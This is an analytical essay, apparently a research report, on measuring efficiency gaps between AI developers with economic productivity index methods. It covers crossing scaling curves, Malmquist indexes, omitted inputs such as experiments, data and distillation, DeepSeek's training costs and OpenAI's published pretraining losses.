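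Li and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training data by comparing old and new datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, while Li and colleagues claimed a 10× gain for their own.

Comparisons of finished models are much less controlled. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Meta's similarly capable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, 11 times as many. The two companies used different chips, data and architectures, as the study acknowledges, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

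Model families trained with one recipe at several sizes are more informative. A reader of Byrnes's post compared DeepMind's Gopher family from 2021 with two families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods, but Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the gap. Training models with Gopher's recipe on the other families' data would show which explanation is right.

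## Does an efficiency gap have a single size?

A perfect experiment on two developers would produce two curves, each showing how one developer's score rises with training compute. The efficiency gap is the horizontal distance between them. If the curves are parallel, the gap is the same size at every score. Otherwise, its size depends on the score, and the developer that is more efficient at one score may be less efficient at another. Economists face this kind of difficulty, called the index-number problem, whenever they measure inflation.

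### Two baskets, two answers

Suppose a household buys only coffee and tea. Over a year, the price of a bag of coffee rises from $2 to $4, and the price of a box of tea falls from $4 to $2. The household used to buy 10 bags of coffee and 5 boxes of tea, and now buys 5 bags and 10 boxes.

A Laspeyres index uses the old basket, which cost $40 at the old prices and costs $50 at the new ones, so it shows a 25 percent rise in prices. A Paasche index uses the new basket, which would have cost $50 at the old prices and costs $40 now, so it shows a 20 percent fall. Both calculations are correct, but they give different weights to coffee and tea. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, which here is √(1.25 × 0.80) = 1, or no change. Statistical offices also build productivity figures from index numbers, and *Productivity Indexes and National Statistics* (Diewert and Fox, 2019) reviews the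 theory behind them.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a 2024 post by Anson Ho, raises the same problem for AI. Ho asks which is larger, the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results, or the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results. The choice of which results to match corresponds to the choice of basket. Ho notes that people often conflate the two quantities, and that there was little reliable experimental evidence about them.

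### Curves that cross

The same question arises for two developers at one date. Let x be log10(C/10^23), so that x is 0 for a training run of 10^23 FLOP and rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the two developers' curves are

A's score = 20 + 10x

B's score = 10 + 15x

A does better in small training runs, but B gains more from scale. Solving each equation for compute gives the following:

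| Score | Compute A needs (FLOP) | Compute B needs (FLOP) | More efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^23 | A, by 4.6× |
| 40 | 10^25 | 10^25 | Neither |
| 50 | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | B, by 2.2× |
| 55 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | B, by 3.2× |

At any score S, A's advantage is 10^((40 − S)/30), so it shrinks tenfold for every 30 points.

Now suppose A's model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, scores 20, and B's model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, scores 55. B would need 4.6 times A's compute to score 20, and A would need 3.2 times B's compute to score 55. A is then 1.2 times as efficient as B by the geometric mean of the two comparisons, √(4.6/3.2).

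That figure makes the developers look nearly equal, although each leads by a factor of more than 3 in one of the two comparisons. Because the curves are straight lines, the mean equals the gap at 37.5, a score halfway between the two models' scores that neither model got. The mean can also change while both developers' methods stay the same. If A used the same methods with 10^25 FLOP, it would score 40, where the developers are equally efficient, and the mean would favour B by 1.8×. Reporting both comparisons is more informative when they disagree this much.

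Measured gaps vary with the score, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows. Ho points out that the estimated halving time in image recognition can differ tenfold depending on the accuracy threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model in effect averages over thresholds, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The evidence is weaker for developers. In data from Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft is ahead of OpenAI across all models but behind it among large ones. This reversal would occur if the two developers' curves crossed, but the samples are small enough that it could also be due to chance.

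Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. In one such formula, capability equals the quality of the methods or the amount of compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose a weak developer has methods of quality 10 and a strong one has methods of quality 100. Both need 5 units of compute to reach a capability of 5, so there is no gap. To reach 50, the strong developer needs 50 units, but the weak one cannot reach it with any amount of compute, so the gap is infinite.

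### The Malmquist index

The geometric mean in the example is a Malmquist index. In 1953 Malmquist proposed comparing baskets of goods by how much each had to be scaled up or down to give a chosen level of satisfaction. Like AI capability, satisfaction can be higher or lower but has no natural unit. *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers and the Measurement of Input, Output, and Productivity* (Caves, Christensen and Diewert, 1982) defined Malmquist indexes for producers.

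For AI developers, let c_A(S) be the compute that A's methods would need to reach score S. For any model with score S and compute C, let

e_A = c_A(S)/C

If e_A is 2, A's methods would have needed twice the compute that the model actually used. With e_B defined in the same way from B's curve, the index for B relative to A is

M = √[(e_A of B's model/e_A of A's model) × (e_B of B's model/e_B of A's model)]

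The ratio with e_A measures both models against A's curve, and the ratio with e_B measures them against B's. In the example, each model lies on its own developer's curve, so e_A of A's model and e_B of B's model are both 1. The other two values are 3.2 and 4.6, so M = √(3.2/4.6), or 0.83. B is therefore 0.83 times as efficient as A, the same result as before.

Economists often scale output instead, measuring how much more a producer could make from the same inputs. This works for tonnes of steel but not for a capability score with an arbitrary zero, because "10 percent more" has no fixed meaning on such a scale.

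Caves and colleagues also showed that, for a flexible class of production functions, the mean of two Malmquist productivity indexes equals a Törnqvist index, apart from a correction for returns to scale. A Törnqvist index weights the growth of each input and output by its share of total value, so economists who have prices can calculate it without estimating the production function. Capability has no price, so researchers who compare AI developers have to estimate the curves.

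### Moving the frontier and moving towards it

The Malmquist index can split productivity change over time into two parts. Efficiency change measures whether a producer has moved closer to the best practice of its day, and technical change measures how far best practice has moved. Economists also call efficiency change "catching up", but it differs from the catch-up progress discussed earlier, which is the fall in the compute needed for an existing capability.

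*Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) applied this split to 17 countries between 1979 and 1988. American productivity grew slightly faster than average, entirely because of technical change. Japan's productivity grew fastest, and almost half of that growth came from efficiency change.

Here is how the split would work for an AI developer:

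1. Last year the developer's model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while the best methods in the field needed 10^24 for the same score. The developer was at 25 percent of best practice.
2. This year its new model uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP again and gets a higher score, for which the best methods now need 2 × 10^24. The developer is at 50 percent of best practice, so efficiency change is a factor of 2.
3. This year's best methods need 2 times less compute than last year's at the old score and 4.5 times less at the new one. Technical change is the geometric mean, √(2 × 4.5) = 3.
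4. The developer's total improvement is 2 × 3 = 6.

In *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues further divide technical change into its size at the old position and a bias. In this example the size is 2 and the bias is √(4.5/2), or 1.5. A scale-dependent innovation would show up in the bias.

These calculations need a best-practice curve. Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues built theirs with a technique now usually called data envelopment analysis. It compares each producer's input with the least input that any observed producer, or any mixture of them, used to make at least as much, without assuming a formula for the production function. Ten Raa and Shestalova (2010) count it among the four main approaches to measuring TFP growth, along with Solow's residual and index numbers.

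Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 28 with 1, 2 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The model that scored 28 used twice as much compute as the one that scored 30, so it is at most 50 percent efficient. A mixture of one fifth of the smallest model and four fifths of the best one would score 28 with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which lowers the figure to 45 percent. Two factories can divide an order in this way, but a developer can't make a working model from fractions of two others, so it makes more sense to leave out mixtures for AI.

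Without mixtures, the technique is close to the fixed-score method and just as sensitive to a single bad figure. For instance, if a distilled model's compute figure leaves out its teacher's compute, that model can set the frontier and make every other model near its score look inefficient. The technique also can't measure the gap at scores that no older model reached, because the old frontier ends below them. The leading AI models usually have such scores.

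### When one number is enough

A single number fully describes the gap between two developers if one curve is a horizontal copy of the other:

c_B(S) = c_A(S)/M at every score S

The equivalent condition in economics is Hicks neutrality, in which better methods multiply output by the same factor whatever the amounts of the inputs, like the A in Solow's equation. Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues prove that the two halves of the Malmquist index always agree only under a condition of this kind. Otherwise, one half can show productivity rising while the other shows it falling. The condition often fails in ordinary industries too. Two of the co-authors had found many cases among Spanish savings banks where curves from different years crossed, and an earlier study had found similar results for Norwegian ferries.

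Algorithmic progress can favour one input over another and still give a single compute factor. In Ho and colleagues' equation for language models, progress makes model size and training text more effective at different rates. A developer that rebalances the two saves the same proportion of compute at any target loss, but generally saves less if it keeps its old balance.

One number is also enough when the question specifies a score. For example, there is one answer to how much compute a developer needs to reproduce a particular existing model, even if the curves cross at a different score.

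### Contradictions between several developers

Ranking several developers requires the pairwise gaps to be consistent. If A is twice as efficient as B, and B is three times as efficient as a third developer, Z, then A should be six times as efficient as Z. This property is called transitivity, and the Malmquist index can lack it when the curves aren't parallel.

Take A and B from the earlier example and add developer Z, whose score is 21 + 10x. Z's methods are slightly better than A's at every scale, by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.3. Z trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, which scores 51. The Malmquist index then gives these results:

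- A is 1.2 times as efficient as B.
- B is 2.2 times as efficient as Z.
- Z is 1.3 times as efficient as A.

No ranking of A, B and Z fits all three pairwise comparisons. Comparing A with Z through B makes A 2.6 times as efficient as Z, but comparing them directly puts Z ahead. This happens because the index compares each pair at a different score. A and B are compared at 37.5, where A is slightly ahead. B and Z are compared at 53, where the result mostly reflects B's advantage in large training runs.

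O'Donnell (2026), in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, gives an example with firms that use one input to make two products. Two firms use the same amount of input and make identical outputs, yet a Fisher index puts one at 2.92 times a base firm's productivity and the other at 2.00 times, because the two face different prices. Another firm uses three times the base firm's input to make three times its output, so its productivity relative to the base firm should be 1, but a chain of Fisher comparisons gives 1.74.

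O'Donnell regards transitivity as a basic requirement of measurement. Some economists treat it as one desirable property among several, and will give it up for weights that better represent the two producers they are comparing. For a ranking of AI developers, O'Donnell's view is more convincing, because developers can't be ranked if A beats B, B beats Z and Z beats A.

Comparing every developer at the same score solves this problem. The order is then always consistent, but it depends on the score. It is Z, A, B at a score of 20 and B, Z, A at 50. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also gives a consistent ranking, because it assumes one slope for every developer. So does Ruan and colleagues' conversion of every model into Llama 2 compute. The consistency of these two methods is not evidence that the curves are parallel.

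The choice of reference can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. A growth rate measured against an old design may therefore be a poor measure of improvement over current models.

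### Rescaling the score

The scale of the capability measure is another choice. On a raw scale, going from 50 to 55 percent counts the same as going from 90 to 95. In log-odds, the second gain is almost four times as large (0.75 against 0.20). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets the units of its index by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande.

A compute factor doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the score scale, because it depends only on the ratio between the lead and the slope. Doubling every score doubles both, so their ratio stays the same. Adding 100 to every score leaves the lead and the slope unchanged.

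Some more drastic changes of scale also cancel out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates its index to time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Each additional index unit multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, so steady progress on the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is 1.05 index units, which corresponds to a time horizon 48 times as long. If a researcher replaces the index with the logarithm of the time horizon, the lead and the slope both become 3.69 times as large, so the compute factor stays the same. In practice, the two measures don't match perfectly (R² = 0.85), so the results would differ somewhat.

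More generally, models that tie on one scale still tie after rescaling. Curves that cross on one scale therefore cross on every other, and curves that are horizontally parallel stay horizontally parallel.

But researchers have only a few points on each curve, and the scale they use for scores affects how they estimate the rest. Suppose a developer's models score 50 percent with 10^24 FLOP and 80 percent with 10^25. The table shows how much compute the developer would need to reach other scores if either the raw score or its log-odds rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

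| Score to match | Straight line in raw scores (FLOP) | Straight line in log-odds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 80% | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 90% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 98% | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

A rival that scores 80 percent with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is 4 times as efficient on either scale. A rival that scores 98 percent with 10^25 FLOP is 4 times as efficient on one scale and 64 times as efficient on the other. The choice of scale has little effect on the measured gap within the range of observed scores, but it matters much more outside that range, especially near the top of a benchmark.

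Mertens and colleagues got similar results from asymmetric versions of the log-odds curve, which is reassuring for scores within the range of their data but less so for extrapolation. Their Shapley shares also depend on the scale. The shares divide up the variation in log-odds, so they would generally change if the regression used raw scores, even if every model kept its rank.

### Changing what counts as capability

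Changing a benchmark's weight in an index can change how models rank, so the effect of the weight doesn't cancel. Suppose developers P and Q use equal compute. P scores 70 on coding and 40 on images, while Q scores 50 on coding and 65 on images. With equal weights, Q leads by 57.5 to 55. With twice the weight on coding, P leads by 60 to 55. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points on both tests, Q is 1.8 times as efficient as P with equal weights, but P is 3.2 times as efficient as Q when coding counts double.

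An index's weights can change by accident. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty essentially doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. In the example, splitting the coding test in two would put P ahead.

Real developers specialise in a similar way. The paper cites an analysis of mostly the same data in which two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general capability. The second, which its author calls "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

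The choice of output can also affect the measured rate of progress. Ho gives the example of context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. It grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose dramatically after a method called FlashAttention appeared, while loss on test data fell fairly steadily throughout. A researcher who measured progress by context length would find a sudden jump that the loss figures don't show.

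O'Donnell describes the benefit-of-the-doubt index, which chooses weights without using prices. It gives each producer the weights that maximize its own score, as long as no producer would score above 1 with those weights. In the example, P could put all its weight on coding and Q all its weight on images, so both would score 1. The index cannot rank one above the other, which is reasonable when each is better at something. If P instead scored higher than Q on every benchmark with the same compute, no positive weights could put Q ahead.

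## What has to be counted as an input?

An efficiency gap depends on which inputs the researcher counts, as well as on the test and score used to measure output. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) showed how much the choice of inputs can matter in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, which re-examined American growth between 1945 and 1965. With conventional measures, growth in labour and capital explained 52 percent of the growth in output. They then weighted different kinds of workers and machines by what each earned, corrected the price indexes for investment goods, and allowed for more intensive use of machines. These changes raised the share explained by inputs to 97 percent, leaving almost no unexplained residual. Edward Denison disputed the adjustment for machine use. Jorgenson and Griliches later scaled it back, and a sizeable residual returned.

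Most estimates for AI count one input, the compute used in the final training run. Suppose capability also depends on another input, Z, such as spending on data:

S = a + d + b·log10(C) + g·log10(Z)

Here d is the contribution of a developer's methods and g is the gain in score from ten times more Z. If a researcher knows b but leaves out Z when comparing developers A and B, then

measured gap = true gap × (Z_A/Z_B)^(g/b)

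Leaving out an input overstates the efficiency of whichever developer uses more of it. If spending ten times as much on data adds 3 points and using ten times as much compute adds 15, a developer that spends ten times as much on data as its rival looks 10^(3/15), or 1.6, times as efficient as it is.

### Experiments and the final run

Before a final run, developers use compute to test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in research compute spending in 2024. The estimated share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

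If every developer had the same share, adding experiments would multiply everyone's compute by the same number and leave the gaps unchanged. When shares differ, the gap between two developers changes by the ratio of their shares. If MiniMax and OpenAI reached the same score with equally expensive final runs, they would look equally efficient, but OpenAI would have spent 2.4 times as much (22.6/9.6) on research compute. Counting only the final run therefore favours the developer that experiments more.

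The factor of 2.4 is fragile because about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent and the factor to 1.3. The figures also measure dollars instead of operations, and chips are probably less busy during experiments than during final runs.

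Whether to count experiments as an input depends on the purpose of the measurement. Developers find their methods through experiments, so a measure of how good those methods are now should leave the experiments out. A measure of how well a company turns resources into capability should include them, spread over all the models that benefit. A company that copies a proven method can skip some of the experiments, so it would look better on the measure that includes them than on the one that leaves them out.

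### Compute after pretraining

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good results. Leaving out this compute makes little difference for some models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 0.2 percent. But *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, which is roughly 50 times as much. Counting only pretraining would make MiniMax-M1 look more efficient than it is.

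Counting operations also understates the cost of reinforcement learning. The model spends much of the time generating answers, which leaves much of the chips' capacity idle. In their simulation, Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining but only 1 to 10 percent in reinforcement learning, so the same number of operations takes several times as many GPU-hours.

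Reasoning models use additional compute each time they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the improvement in benchmark scores coincided with more expensive answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best-value models' scores, measured in log-odds, rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the test held constant. The reduction was smaller in competition mathematics, from 2.6 to 2.2.

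This suggests that a developer whose models reason at length can look much more efficient than it is, at least on science questions. But controlling for cost did not change the trend among the record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, though there were only seven, too few for this to be conclusive.

### Chips and researchers

Jorgenson and Griliches adjusted for the quality of machines, and chips differ in quality too. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, the two chips have the same computing power, but the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A count of operations leaves out both the slower connections and the engineering DeepSeek needed to overcome them. A count of GPU-hours includes any time lost to those connections, which would make DeepSeek's methods look worse than they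 are.

Growth in nominal computing power can also be a poor measure of growth in inputs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity had therefore become about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

Engineering that keeps chips busy can be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 percent of peak speed. When the company buys more chips, connection problems reduce the figure to 40 percent, and its engineers then bring it back to 60. Their work makes training 1.5 times faster, but that gain already appears in the larger number of operations, so it should not also be added to algorithmic efficiency.

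Researchers are a smaller expense than compute, but not a negligible one. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, staff account for about 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 23 percent of Z.ai's. Leaving researchers out of the inputs favours developers with larger or better research teams. Pay is an imperfect measure of the difference between teams. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Some of that pay gap may reflect ability, but some reflects living costs and competition between employers.

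### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

Developers also buy data. They pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and build or buy training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise. Beren Millidge has argued that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really improvement in training data. On this view, newer models often have much the same design as older ones but learn from material chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

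Steven Byrnes partly agrees in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, noting that companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if it didn't help. He roughly divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into cheaper hardware, better data (a factor of 8), better learning algorithms (5) and engineering (2.5). Data would then be the largest single factor, but slightly less than half of the non-hardware gain on a logarithmic scale. These figures are guesses, and GPT-2 was compared with nanochat, Karpathy's cheaper model, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where carefully chosen educational text should help most.

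Millidge's argument runs into difficulty because data and algorithms are often useful only together. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are of limited use without a reinforcement learning method that can learn from them, and the method achieves nothing without problems. Suppose the new data and the new method each save no compute alone, but together reduce it by a factor of 4. The Shapley calculation would credit each with a factor of 2, although neither achieves that by itself. Synthetic data makes their contributions even harder to separate, because better models and algorithms produce it.

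When comparing developers, it is more useful to distinguish data that a rival could buy from the skill of choosing or making it. If a company pays $100 million for expert answers, researchers should count that spending as an input. Getting more from the same public web pages through better filtering is instead an improvement in method. Published compute factors combine the two, so a gap could reflect either a larger data budget or better judgement about data.

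### A rival's model as an input

Experiments with distillation give some idea of how much a stronger model is worth as an input. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The results, as Epoch AI reports them, were as follows:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
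| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are mathematics tests. The 7-billion-parameter student almost matches its teacher on MATH but falls far behind on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, interprets the results as a severalfold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and a saving of several orders of magnitude on MATH.

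Ho doubts that savings this large extend to a model's general abilities, and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so it can explain at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56 percent of comparisons. Ho takes these cases as weak evidence that distillation saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of skills. But smaller students lose more of the teacher's ability, and distilled models may be unusually well tuned to benchmarks.

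Generating the teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher. R1's students learned from about 4 billion tokens. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so generating that text took about 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much.

A researcher who adds only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers will still find the student very efficient. Adding all the teacher's training compute instead would make the student look less efficient than its teacher, as with DistilBERT. Neither figure isolates the efficiency of the student developer's own methods. To do that, the researcher would have to divide out the saving from distillation. If a developer looks 8 times as efficient as a rival that doesn't distil, and distillation cuts the compute needed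 by a factor of 4, the developer's own methods are twice as efficient as the rival's.

The correction matters most for developers that train on the outputs of competitors' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Denain and Wu put MiniMax's share at over 13 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, even 10 million exchanges would supply 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the models distilled from R1 were trained on. Outsiders can't tell how much compute any such training saved.

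### DeepSeek's training bill

The DeepSeek-V3 report puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Many readers took this as the cost of developing the model, although the report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size and the amount of training text.

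SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek has access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Renting 20,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $350 million. SemiAnalysis also puts DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million. Spread over an assumed four years, these costs come to about $640 million a year.

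Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, is a reasonable comparison. Its training cost tens of millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's account of the SemiAnalysis report. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $9.7 billion in total. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so dividing by four gives a rough figure for 2024. The table assumes that the two models are equally capable and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train.

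| What counts as the input | DeepSeek | Anthropic | DeepSeek's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million | $30 million | 5× |
| Research compute for a year | $350 million | $1.0 billion | 3× |
| All spending for a year | $640 million | $2.4 billion | 4× |

Each comparison puts DeepSeek ahead by a factor of 3 to 5. Comparing the cost of its final training run with Anthropic's total spending would give a factor of more than 400. Much of the surprise at DeepSeek's spending came from mismatched comparisons like this.

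The individual factors are very uncertain. "Tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $90 million, which would put the first advantage anywhere from 4× to 16×. The second row is calculated as if DeepSeek used its chips only for research. They also handle trading and customers' requests, so the row probably understates the advantage. But TechSpot reports around 50,000 chips in total, which at the same rent would reduce the advantage to about 1.2×. The last row omits DeepSeek's salaries. None of the rows includes anything DeepSeek may have learned from Claude's outputs as an input.

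The research costs also cover more than one model. If V3's final run had taken the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI or MiniMax, the research behind it would have cost $25 million to $58 million. The rest of the $350 million would have gone to other models or to work other than research.

### Why prices are a poor substitute

Many inputs are hidden, but what developers charge is an unreliable guide to their efficiency because a price includes a profit margin as well as a cost. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar, using separate data on physical output and prices. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so measuring productivity by revenue understated their advantage. It also understated the productivity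 of new plants, which charged less than established ones.

The same problem would arise for AI developers. In Epoch AI's figures, revenue is about 1.7 times the cost of inference compute (the compute used to run models for customers) at Anthropic, 1.4 times at MiniMax and 3 times at Z.ai. If MiniMax and Z.ai could serve the same model at the same cost, these ratios would make Z.ai look less than half as efficient. The ratios are only a rough guide to margins, because revenue can include products other than access to models.

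*The Price of Progress* tries to remove margins and hardware from the fall in prices over time. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and works in four steps:

1. Multiply the number of tokens a model uses on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charges. This gives the cost of running the test, including any long reasoning.
2. Keep the models that no earlier model beats on both score and cost, and estimate how fast cost falls at a given score.
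3. Repeat the estimate for open-weight models only. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost.
4. Divide by the yearly improvement in hardware for the same money.

| Yearly fall in cost at a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

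The two tests differ by a factor of two in the first row but nearly agree in the other two. This is what one would expect if shrinking margins explained the faster fall on AIME. The 90 percent intervals for the last row are wide, at 1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9×.

The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, but the title of their source refers to a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimates to about 3.5× and 3.6×. The choice of models matters more. Including all open-weight models, instead of only the best-value ones, lowers the adjusted rate to 1.9× on AIME and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond rate would mean that costs rose slightly.

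Open-weight prices may also differ from hosts' costs. A reader of an earlier version, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, pointed out that hosts may set prices for fast responses when slower service would be cheaper, or keep prices high to signal quality. Its co-authors agreed about the first problem and hoped that using the cheapest host would reduce it.

Even with perfect competition, the 3× rate would include unpaid inputs. Byrnes attributes most of that rate to distillation, since small models improve as their teacher models do. That would fit the GPQA Diamond results, where the cost of reaching high scores fell 31× a year and the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7×. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

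*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the 3.2× figure half the weight in its pooled estimate and treats its closeness to the pretraining rate as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. But they can easily diverge. When a developer trains a small model for unusually long to make it cheap to run, efficiency rises if measured by prices but falls if measured by training compute.

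## What do the developers' own records add?

Outside researchers see only the models a company releases, and they usually have to guess how much compute was used to train the closed ones. In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, Anthropic replied with its own loss curve, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. These internal records show how fast each company has improved better than benchmark tables do. They don't show the efficiency gap between the two companies, because both plotted loss against date rather than compute.

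### OpenAI's losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and base shared safety standards on it. The post gives the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that loss is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a loss of L means a typical probability of e^(−L). GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model reached about 0.76. Those losses correspond to typical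 probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before. Scaling laws have diminishing returns, so they would suggest a slowdown. The size of the acceleration depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

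The early line hides how unevenly loss fell. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did fourteen months later.

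Methods may have improved even where such a graph is flat, since a later model may have reached the same loss with less compute. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same loss, the efficiency gain between them is the ratio of their training compute. OpenAI's graph doesn't show that ratio. Raschka asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is what productivity accounting needs.

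### A backlog or a faster pace?

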